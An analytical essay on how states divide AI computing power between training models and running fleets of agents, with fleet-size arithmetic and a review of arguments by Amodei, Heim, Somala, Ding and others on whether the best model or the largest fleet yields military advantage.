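# Training compute and deployment compute as sources of military advantage from AI

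## How computing power becomes trained models and working AI agents

AI systems that write software, translate intercepted messages or search computer networks for weak points run on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. The computing power these chips supply is called compute, and analysts measure it in arithmetic operations, chips or hours of chip time. A state can use its AI chips to train a better model or to run more copies of the model it already has, but a chip that is busy with one job is not available for the other.

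Defence ministries have to decide how much training compute and how much deployment compute they want. Governments that restrict the chip trade, as the United States has done towards China since October 2022, face the same decision less directly. A rule that slows a rival's work on new models may do little to stop it from running the ones it already has, and the reverse can also happen.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given date. An AI agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, for instance to search files and run commands. A state's fleet is all the agents it can run at the same time. The state has to divide its computing power between improving its model and running a larger fleet,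 but these uses overlap because a good part of making a model now consists of running one.

### Training

Developers make a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in huge amounts of text (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned most of its general knowledge. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) estimates that the leading models of that time were trained on around 15 trillion tokens of text. Results improve fairly predictably as developers add compute and data, and for about a decade larger pre-training runs were the main way to make better models.

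Since 2024, developers have put growing effort into a later stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, usually many times. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) treated this as a new scaling law, in which performance rises with the compute used both in training and when the model is run, since the resulting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

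Around both stages, developers also use a great deal of computing that does not directly produce a released model. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training text and abandon runs that go wrong. Lin and Heim compare the process to a chemistry laboratory trying many mixtures and discarding the failures before it finds a formula. "Training compute" covers all of this work as well as the final training run, which comes last and produces the version that a company releases.

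### Inference

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, explains step by step what the chips do.

The chips first process all the input tokens in parallel and keep intermediate results in memory so that later steps need not repeat the work. The model then generates its output one token at a time, adding each token to the text and using its active parameters again to produce the next. Active parameters are the ones used for a given token, which in many models are only a fraction of the total. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter, plus further computation that grows with the length of the text the model is processing.

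Reading tokens keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but writing them mostly leaves the units waiting for data from memory, so the chip performs far fewer operations than its rated speed allows. Operators recover some of this lost capacity by serving many users together, so that the chips load the parameters once and then write a token for each of several hundred people. Epoch AI calculated that on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, adding requests of 8,000 tokens raises total output until about 870 are running at once. Beyond that, extra requests only slow the others down. For requests of 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130. Agents work with long texts, so they need more computing power per token.

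### Where training and inference overlap

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts that the checker scores is inference, and it takes up much of the computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore assumed that chips do a smaller share of their rated work in this stage than in pre-training. Producing artificial training text is also inference, since an existing model writes it for the next one. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Heim predicted that the distinction between training and deployment would become "increasingly fuzzy". His example was the Go program AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself, so it was training and running at the same time.

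Development and deployment also overlap in a newer way, because agents now do some AI research. The AI company Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish how they allocate compute, and it released a snapshot of its own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July 2026. That compute would be counted as development, although much of it was presumably used to run agents.

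A state can use a fleet of AI agents to help build a better model, and wide use of a model also yields data and feedback for its successor. Training compute and deployment compute are therefore less separate than the terms suggest. A state still has to choose how to divide its computing power between improving models and carrying out operations, because an agent that is writing training problems is not searching an enemy's network.

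### How companies divide their compute

Like states, AI companies must divide their computing power between developing models and running them. The table shows what several companies spend on research and development (experiments, synthetic data and final training runs together) and on inference. Epoch AI compiled the figures for Anthropic from press reports and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from the documents each published when it went public. The OpenAI row combines Denain and Wu's estimate of research spending with an inference figure that Epoch AI also took from press reports.

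| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

All four spent more on making models than on running them for customers. Commercial success does not seem to have changed this at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared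 with $433 million in all of 2023.

Final training runs account for a small share of research compute spending. Denain and Wu put them at 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to working out what to do in the final run. They note that a competitor who learns what worked could in principle repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. The evidence from these three companies is mixed, since MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not.

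These figures are in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs. The split also reflects competition for customers who can switch to a better model within the hour, which pushes companies towards research. An armed force at war might well want the opposite split, and the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI provide no evidence on whether it would be right.

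A developer can't always move chips between serving customers and research. Some customers use a developer's models through another company's cloud service, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no operational control over those chips and so can't use them for research. When the developer does control the chips, the two uses compete directly. Heim wondered whether companies run their experiments at night, when fewer people are using the chatbots.

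### From chips to agents

The size of a fleet follows from a simple division:

**fleet size = tokens per second the chips can produce ÷ tokens per second one agent uses**

Suppose a state has finished a final training run of 10^26 operations, which took three months, and wants to know how many agents the same chips could have run instead. Its model has 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, it needs 4×10^11 operations per token, ignoring the extra computation for long texts.

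At 4×10^11 operations per token, a training run of 10^26 operations uses enough computing power to generate 250 trillion tokens, if chips write tokens as efficiently as they train. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would take about 158,000 years to produce them, so the run would be worth about 158,000 agent-years. Chips are less efficient at writing tokens, however, and at a quarter of their training efficiency the total drops to about 40,000 agent-years. Spread over the three months that the run took, that is roughly 158,000 agents working at once. This matches the earlier figure only because a quarter of the efficiency and a quarter of a year cancel out. An agent-year is 8,760 hours, more than four times a person's working year.

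Changing any of these assumptions raises or lowers the estimate proportionally. If the model needs ten times as many operations per token, the state can run only a tenth as many agents, about 16,000. Reducing the speed to 35 tokens a second, the minimum that Epoch AI assumed a user would accept, has a smaller effect, increasing the fleet to about 226,000. The fleet grows further if agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load.

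The quarter is a defensible guess. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, they used 5% to 20% in the body of the article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Dividing the reinforcement learning rates by the pre-training rates, low end by low end and high end by high end, gives ratios from a fifteenth to somewhat more than half. The fleet would then number between about 42,000 and 360,000.

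The example leaves out reading, which is probably its biggest fault. Agents read far more than they write because they go back over files, error messages and their own earlier steps. Epoch AI's agent scenarios have 25 or 128 tokens read for each token written. At the lower ratio, if the chips read at full training efficiency, each written token requires the equivalent of 29 tokens of training-grade work instead of four, and the fleet shrinks from 158,000 to about 22,000.

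Reusing stored results recovers much of that loss. An agent's input at each step is mostly the same text as at the step before, so the chips can reuse their earlier work. In the coding-agent benchmark from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), reuse covered more than 95% of lookups. At that rate the hypothetical fleet returns to about 120,000, ignoring the memory that the stored results occupy. Managing this reuse well could matter as much as a new generation of chips.

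Epoch AI's published estimates provide a check on the method. Epoch estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The total was 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. At 50 tokens a second per agent, the chips could run 400 million agents with the shortest requests and 10 million with the longest, or about 118 and three per chip.

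On Denain and Wu's figures for an older chip, the hypothetical run would have occupied some 37,000 to 86,000 chips, or two to four agents per chip. A Blackwell chip does around ten times as much arithmetic when it calculates with 4-bit numbers, as Epoch AI assumed, and Kimi K2.6 needs about a quarter of the operations per token. With those two corrections, the simple method gives roughly 80 to 190 agents per chip. That agrees with Epoch AI's result for short requests but is several dozen times its result for the longest ones. Epoch AI's model does not include the reuse of stored results, so its figure for the longest requests is probably too low for real agents. Still, the length of the text each agent keeps in its context affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation.

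A later, higher Epoch AI estimate, by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, put the upper bound on the number of agents that could soon exist at nearly 2 billion, assuming they run on cheap models. The Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so scaling up the earlier estimate of 400 million agents would give around a billion. Smaller models or another year of chip production could plausibly supply the rest. The estimate is this large mainly because it assumes a cheap model. The same chips running a frontier model on long tasks might support a hundredth as many agents.

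For a given model and workload, the number of AI agents that can run is proportional to computing power, so Heim said that ten times the compute means ten times the agents, or "employees". *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), forecasts that compute may become directly convertible into many kinds of cognitive labour. However, the number of agents that a given amount of compute can run keeps changing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6 while plain computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Operations per second leave out memory and the links between chips, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed a different index. An old count of operations is therefore a poor guide to how many agents can run today.

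### Three quantities that debates confuse

Arguments about AI and military power often conflate a country's largest training run, the total stock of chips inside its borders, and the chips its armed forces can use. A country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another.

Lawmakers have set thresholds for AI models by the number of operations used in training. According to Caputo, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10^26 operations, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The size of a country's largest run is a rough guide to how good its best model is. OpenAI used less compute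 in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI notes that the total cost of developing GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included. The largest run is also a poor guide to a country's total stock of chips. The hypothetical run above needed fewer than 90,000 chips of an older type for three months, and a country with a modest supply could gather that many if it put other work aside.

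The national stock, counted in chips or in multiples of some standard chip, limits experiments, final runs and the fleet together. The claim that the United States leads is based on this stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone there since 2022, and about 10% to China. Any count goes out of date quickly, because new capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Who uses a nation's chips can also change within months, because companies rent capacity to one another. SpaceX, for example, built data centres for its own AI work and now rents part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes.

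The share of a country's chips that its armed forces can use matters most in a war and is the hardest figure to estimate. Private companies own most of the chips and have already sold most of the output. In peacetime a military has its own data centres and whatever it rents. In an emergency a government could claim far more, but the transfer would take time, and the chips would be in civilian buildings, run civilian software and may lack the security that secret work requires. A larger military share can easily make up for a smaller total stock. If a country has enough chips to run 10 million agents but its military can use only 1% of them, it has 100,000 military agents. A rival with a fifth as many chips has 200,000 if its military can use 10% of them.

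## The view that the best model decides

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that in some respects came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. Within days Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made US controls on chip exports to China more important. His essay is still the clearest statement of the view that the country with the most capable model gains the military advantage.

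In Amodei's illustration, a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to reach the same result for less, and he guessed that this made a given level of ability about four times cheaper each year. Companies spend the savings on training smarter models, because those are worth more to them. A cheap and good Chinese model was therefore roughly in line with this trend, and it did not reduce the number of chips that the strongest future models would need. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, costing at least tens of billions of dollars.

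Amodei thought the outcome then depended on whether China could also get millions of chips. If it could, the world would be "bipolar", and both powers would have "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many, because smugglers can hide tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to hide a million.

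Amodei thought China could pull ahead in the bipolar world even if American models were just as good. He wrote that China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses, and that its industrial base could then help it to "a commanding lead". So even on his account, factories and political focus decide the outcome when the models are equal. He wants the United States to have the better model partly because he fears it would lose on those other factors.

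Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives a fuller version of this view. It describes four fronts on which the United States and China compete: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (who works AI into the economy and the state most effectively), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable while the economy changes). Anthropic ranks intelligence first, because it expects the abilities of frontier models to cause the largest geopolitical changes and because better models also win customers. But it concedes that China could gain advantages that "overcome an intelligence deficit" if it put slightly weaker models to work faster in its economy and security services.

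Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, American companies release a much better model in 2028 and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic would pursue this lead mostly through chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

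Anthropic argues that a year's lead in models would matter greatly to an armed force because new abilities can appear suddenly, better models speed up research, and they can be put to use quickly in the field. Any one of these arguments could fail even if the others hold.

### Sudden new abilities

Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. The model can find weak points in software and chain them without human help. Chaining matters because one flaw often gives an attacker very little. A bug in a web browser might let hostile code run inside a sealed-off area of memory, but the attacker then needs another bug to get out of that area and perhaps a third to take control of the machine. An agent that finds only some of the bugs it needs has no working attack. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used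 the model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model earlier, the Chinese government would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure.

An ability of this sort has a threshold. A state whose model cannot complete the chain has nothing it can use, and running more copies of that model may not help. The first state to cross the threshold has, for a while, an ability that its rivals lack.

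*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior American security officials, describes moves in military planning that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Its classic case is rearranging supply lines. Suppose that such a trap does its harm at the tenth decision, and that one side's planning system can reliably look twelve decisions ahead while the other's can look only eight ahead. The stronger planner can set the trap and the weaker one will fall into it, but the same trap would fail against the stronger planner. Looking nine decisions ahead would not help the weaker side here, but looking ten ahead would remove the danger.

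However, how far ahead a system can plan also depends on how much compute it has when it runs. Pruet and colleagues define the planning horizon as what a system can manage under realistic limits of time and computing power, and they note that a model can do many tasks it fails at low effort when it uses more compute to think. A state with a slightly weaker model and plenty of spare chips might therefore cross the same threshold by letting the model think for longer. That weakens the link between thresholds and training compute in particular.

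The Mythos example also has weaknesses. The Firefox figures come from Anthropic and concern a defender repairing its own product, so they are good evidence that the model finds bugs but only indirect evidence about attacks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that he was not convinced AI would help attackers more than defenders. He read the Firefox team's account as showing that many of its systems were already fairly hard to break. He saw some validity in the claim that Beijing would have had first access, since Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply to AI laboratories, but he found it unclear whom those rules cover. A threshold also gives an advantage only until the rival crosses it, and the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more", according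 to Chan's testimony to a US House committee.

### Faster research

A better model can also speed up weapons development. Anthropic expects frontier models to shorten research cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, which would extend a lead in AI to the other technologies a modern military buys.

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to show how strange the results could be. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing science advance ten times faster than it does now, by 2040 the field would be where the old pace would have taken it by 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first goes on patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of the level expected when that boat retires, around 2080. These boats deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them and destroy them in a first strike.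 Three NATO countries and Russia depend on such submarines for deterrence.

The example is hypothetical and the tenfold figure is illustrative, but something like it is plausible. Superconducting sensors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and researchers use generative AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and would be easier to use at sea. But a state that knows how to detect submarines still has to manufacture the sensors and spread them across an ocean. AI may speed up that work much less than the science, and the submarines' owner would have the intervening years to respond.

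The other half of the argument is about AI research. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find more efficient methods, which get more out of every chip it has. As models take over part of the research, each generation helps to build the next, and in Anthropic's view an advantage in compute then turns into a durable lead in AI. By the autumn of 2026 this was no longer only a forecast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building its successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this loop as central to the American debate over technology controls.

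Amodei no longer wants the self-improvement loop to run without limits, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without any real human check. He still holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A leader that accepts a speed limit gives up some of the compounding gains that were supposed to make its lead last. The two aims therefore conflict unless its rival also slows down or has too few chips to take advantage.

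Both halves of the research argument depend on running models in large numbers. A model that could design a better sensor contributes nothing until agents use chip time on designs, simulations and failed attempts. Pruet and colleagues therefore ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing power would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They leave the question open, but they also warn that a nation could spend so much on the wrong path for AI that it falls behind one that invested more wisely.

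### Weeks from release to use

Anthropic claims that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones, the regime that controls the model can field it "in weeks, not years". If fielding took years, a one-year lead could end before any unit had used the better model.

According to Ding, the source Anthropic cites is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where a country fighting for its survival has cut the cycle of developing and testing military equipment to weeks. He adds that people have oversold AI's part in the drones there. More broadly, he objects that technologies with wide uses have spread slowly through economies and armed forces, based on his study of more than ten of them. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Richard Danzig,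 a former Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point in an interview with Pruet and colleagues. He said that AI's military effect depends mostly on "the assimilation process" and compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast with a jaw wired shut.

The claim that militaries can switch to a better model within weeks is probably right for some work and wrong for most. A unit that already uses AI agents to break into computer networks can switch about as fast as a software company can. Switching would probably take longer for targeting and drone swarms, which also depend on weapons, radio links, rules of engagement and soldiers' trust in the result. But even Ding allows that self-improving AI might spread faster than earlier technologies did.

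Fast adoption also helps the side that is behind. If a new model takes only weeks to field, a rival that catches up after eight months has a comparable weapon in service a few weeks later. The leader's advantage then lasts about as long as the gap between the models, unless the leader has used that time to do something irreversible.

### Smooth and abrupt improvement

Most of the disagreement is about how AI ability grows with resources. Pruet and colleagues set out two limiting cases. In one, AI improves gradually as developers add resources, so a country slightly behind has slightly worse AI. In the other, ability jumps abruptly at certain levels of resources, so a small lead in reaching the right level could be decisive.

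Amodei's own illustration is an example of the gentle case. In it, every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the share of coding tasks a model solves. If a developer spends $100 million on a model that solves 60% of the tasks, a rival that spends half as much gets one that solves about 54%. A six-point gap seems unlikely to decide a war.

Steady improvement on individual steps can still produce an abrupt improvement on a whole operation. If an operation needs twenty steps in a row to succeed, with no chance to repair a mistake, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it about 1% of the time. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 67% of the time. A commander would see the model go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Real agents can often notice and correct their errors, which makes the rise in success less steep than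 this.

Pruet and colleagues mention an intermediate case, "spiky AI", with extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. This seems the best description of the evidence so far. A small lead in models could matter a great deal for attacks on computer networks, but much less for planning a supply convoy, where a slightly worse schedule would still be usable.

The leader is also in more danger if the benefits of AI arrive abruptly. When they arrive gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by waiting. But if it believes the rival is about to cross a decisive threshold, waiting may look worse than a pre-emptive strike. Those who hold that the best model decides military advantage therefore also have to explain how the leader would avoid or withstand a strike in the months before its advantage arrived.

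The size of the gap matters as well as the shape of the curve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. Three years is longer than the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for if governments adopt its policies, and much longer than the lead of "at least several months" it estimated in May 2026. So the comparison is little help in judging the current gap. In the abrupt case a shorter lead might be enough, but proponents of the view would then have to identify the threshold and show that the leader can exploit it in time.

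### The geniuses are running copies

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes both how good a model is and how many copies of it are running. In the June 2026 essay, Amodei imagined 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and so on. All of them are copies of one model or a handful of models, so the most famous argument for the best model also assumes a very large number of running copies.

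Epoch AI's range is about three to 118 agents per Blackwell chip, so a hundred million agents would need between about 850,000 and 34 million chips. The upper figure is ten times the number of Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025. Reusing stored results would lower it, but a model that deserves to be called a "genius" might well need more computing per token than the Chinese model Epoch AI assumed.

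Amodei's side can reply, with good reason, that whoever can train such a model usually owns enough chips to run it. Even a training run of 10^26 operations, small by the standards he has in mind, uses chips that could afterwards run about 158,000 agents. Developers also own far more hardware than their best-known run required, as Amodei noted of DeepSeek and its American competitors in 2025. If training the model requires "millions of chips", then on Epoch AI's range the owner of a million chips could run between 3 million and 118 million agents once training ends.

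The reply is strong for the country that trains the model, but only if that country is willing to stop training. It can't have the full fleet and compound at full speed at the same time. The reply also doesn't cover a state that gets the model some other way. In a forum discussion of Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. The commenter added that, on a charitable reading, Amodei's view is that the thieves would probably lack the inference compute to compete. If that defence works, a country can have the best model in the world and still lose because it lacks the chips to run it.

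OpenAI's researchers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track what they call National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can produce tokens of a given quality. This measure reflects both the quality of the model and the size of the fleet.

### Anthropic's interest, and how the view has changed

Anthropic sells frontier models, and the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that the company was ahead in the commercial race when Amodei called for slowing it, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a $30 trillion market. Chinese state media make the charge of commercial self-interest more bluntly. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes an observer who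 called Amodei's position "hostile" and "groundless".

A commercial motive doesn't make the argument false, and it doesn't seem to fully explain some of the company's conduct. Chhabra says that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies worldwide that are majority-owned by entities in restricted countries such as China, which must have cost it some revenue. The motive is a better reason to discount claims that nobody else can check. Others can only partly check Anthropic's assertion that Mythos Preview changed the strategic picture, or its estimate of how far ahead American models are.

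Amodei has held to the policy. In January 2026, when the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he compared the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his September essay, he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay.

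In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost everyone in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's paper of May 2026 placed transformative AI in 2028. Ding mocked the change as a prophecy that is always two years away. However, the original range runs to the end of 2027, and a slip of a year or so is modest for a forecast of this kind. By September 2026 Amodei was describing a three-to-five-year window in which AI would matter most geopolitically, and he thought his measures could widen the American lead "significantly" in that time.

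The view that the best model decides is less plausible for a long contest than for a short one. If the contest were over in 2027, a lead of a few months at the right moment might settle it. Over three to five years, a rival has time to build factories, train soldiers and copy what works. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model is supposed to become military domination, and why the account leaves out manufacturing, energy and logistics. Anthropic's answer in *2028* is the compounding loop, which would make the advantage large before the rival could use its other strengths. In July 2026, however, the company warned that Chinese laboratories were rapidly closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on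 China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

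## The view that the largest fleet of agents decides

If a rival can match the best model, by its own research or by copying, the size of the fleet becomes the main difference between the two sides. Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips, made this argument about the United States and China in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but he thought the United States would keep the larger advantage because it had roughly ten times as much compute and could therefore run about ten times as many "virtual employees."

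Chinese models did not reach parity on that schedule, and by Chan's account the best of them still trailed a year later. This doesn't weaken Heim's argument, because a country slightly behind on models and far behind on chips is at a disadvantage in both.

### Why a chip shortage reaches the fleet first

Heim compared AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can make one excellent product, but it can't make many units, pays more for each, and has little capacity left to try out new products. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over a much larger output and can use some of its lines for experiments. In the same way, a country short of chips can gather enough for one flagship model, but it supports fewer laboratories, trains fewer models at once and serves fewer users.

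Suppose one country has 10 million AI chips, another has 1 million, and a competitive training run occupies 200,000 chips for three months. The run takes 2% of the larger stock and 20% of the smaller one, so both countries can do it. During the run, the larger country has 9.8 million chips left for other uses and the smaller has 800,000, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to about 12. If the run needs 500,000 chips, the ratio rises to 19. The smaller country can no longer compete for the best model only when a run needs more than a million chips, but its companies and ministries are short of AI long before runs get that large.

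A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that chip controls have failed. Heim thought American policymakers alarmed by DeepSeek's benchmark scores were watching the wrong measure. His figure of ten for the ratio of American to Chinese compute is a round number. The ratio is closer to six in a chart from the same article, which shows 77% of compute in the United States and 12% in China.

Heim was writing about economies. His examples are drug discovery, logistics, industrial robots and AI research, and he expected the gains to strengthen a country's power over time. This is a slow route to military advantage, much like having a larger steel industry. For a fleet of agents to decide a war more directly, the armed forces need access to the agents and work for them to do, and having many chips in the country guarantees neither.

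### Inference as a source of better models

Heim treats the quality of a model and the size of a fleet as separate advantages, but Venkat Somala's *Ban the H20* connects them. Somala, who had worked for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote the essay in early 2025 to urge a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration imposed such a ban that April (ChinaTalk, *EMERGENCY POD*). Somala argued that inference had become a driver of progress in AI, while American policy still aimed mainly at training.

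He pointed first to reasoning models. Developers can use the models' best chains of reasoning as training text for the underlying model. The improved model becomes a better reasoning model, which produces better training text. Each round of this loop requires inference.

AI agents add to the demand for inference compute because they run continuously instead of answering one question, and some learn from the results of their own actions. Automated research could matter most, because if agents can design model architectures and plan experiments, a laboratory with more inference compute can run more of them in parallel and explore more ideas. Somala thought that a small early advantage in inference might compound into a decisive lead. Amodei expects a similar loop, but one that starts from having the best model rather than the capacity to run copies.

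Somala acknowledged that automated research also needs training compute to run the experiments that agents propose. If running experiments is the slowest step, a larger fleet of research agents only adds to the experiments waiting to be run. This seems a serious limit, because companies already spend far more on experiments and other development work than on final training runs. Inference probably now helps improve models but doesn't replace training compute.

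Somala also thought that a contest over inference would suit China's scattered stock of chips. In 2023 many Chinese companies bought chips to build their own large models, and many later gave up. An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, observed that many of the country's advertised "10,000-GPU clusters" were collections of unconnected chips in different places. Such chips are of little use for a large pre-training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. They can still run agents, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips and the chips' owners can use open-weight models. A country can therefore use more of its stock for a fleet of agents than for a flagship training run.

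### The thirtyfold efficiency gain

Somala's most striking claim is that better software could cancel out the American lead in hardware. He put the cost of running DeepSeek's R1 at about a twenty-seventh of the cost of running OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model of comparable ability. He then supposed that export controls left China with a fifteenth of the American hardware, and that Chinese models ran thirty times more efficiently. On those assumptions, China could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States:

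**relative inference = relative hardware × relative efficiency = 1/15 × 30 = 2**

The multiplication is right, but the result holds only while the efficiency gain stays in China. If American companies adopt the same methods, both sides get thirty times as much from their chips, and China is back to a fifteenth of the American total. Even partial copying is enough to reverse the result. American companies would draw level if they became twice as efficient, and if they became ten times as efficient, China would have a fifth of their inference.

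Copying is likely because Chinese laboratories publish much of what they do. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, so an American company could run the model that Somala praised. Chan reported that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had already adopted DeepSeek's method for reducing the compute and memory that long texts require. A reader of Somala's essay asked whether Western firms could do the same. Chan's example involves two Chinese companies, but engineers in California can read the same published papers.

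The figure of 27 also looks too high as a measure of the engineering gap. It seems to be the ratio of the two companies' prices, which include profit margins. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a 27-fold gap would represent more than two years of progress, which is hard to believe of two models released a few months apart.

Somala raised a case in which his arithmetic could hold for a while. Chinese laboratories might stop publishing their best methods if the strategic situation changed. A state that kept a large efficiency gain secret until a crisis would have a bigger fleet than one would expect from its chips, and its rival might not know. The advantage would last until the rival stole the method or found a similar one.

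### Counting a fleet and assembling one

Chip counts miss such differences in efficiency, which is one reason to measure output, as Pruet and colleagues propose to do with National Inference Compute. The measure counts only a sustained rate of tokens, so it excludes short bursts. It also requires the tokens to meet a quality standard, so a country can't raise its score by running a tiny model on every chip. If the standard is the quality of a frontier model, a country without such a model scores zero however many chips it owns.

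The metric would also need a standard task. Epoch AI's estimate for the world's Blackwell chips varied by a factor of forty depending on the length of the text, so two governments with identical fleets could report figures that far apart if they used different tasks.

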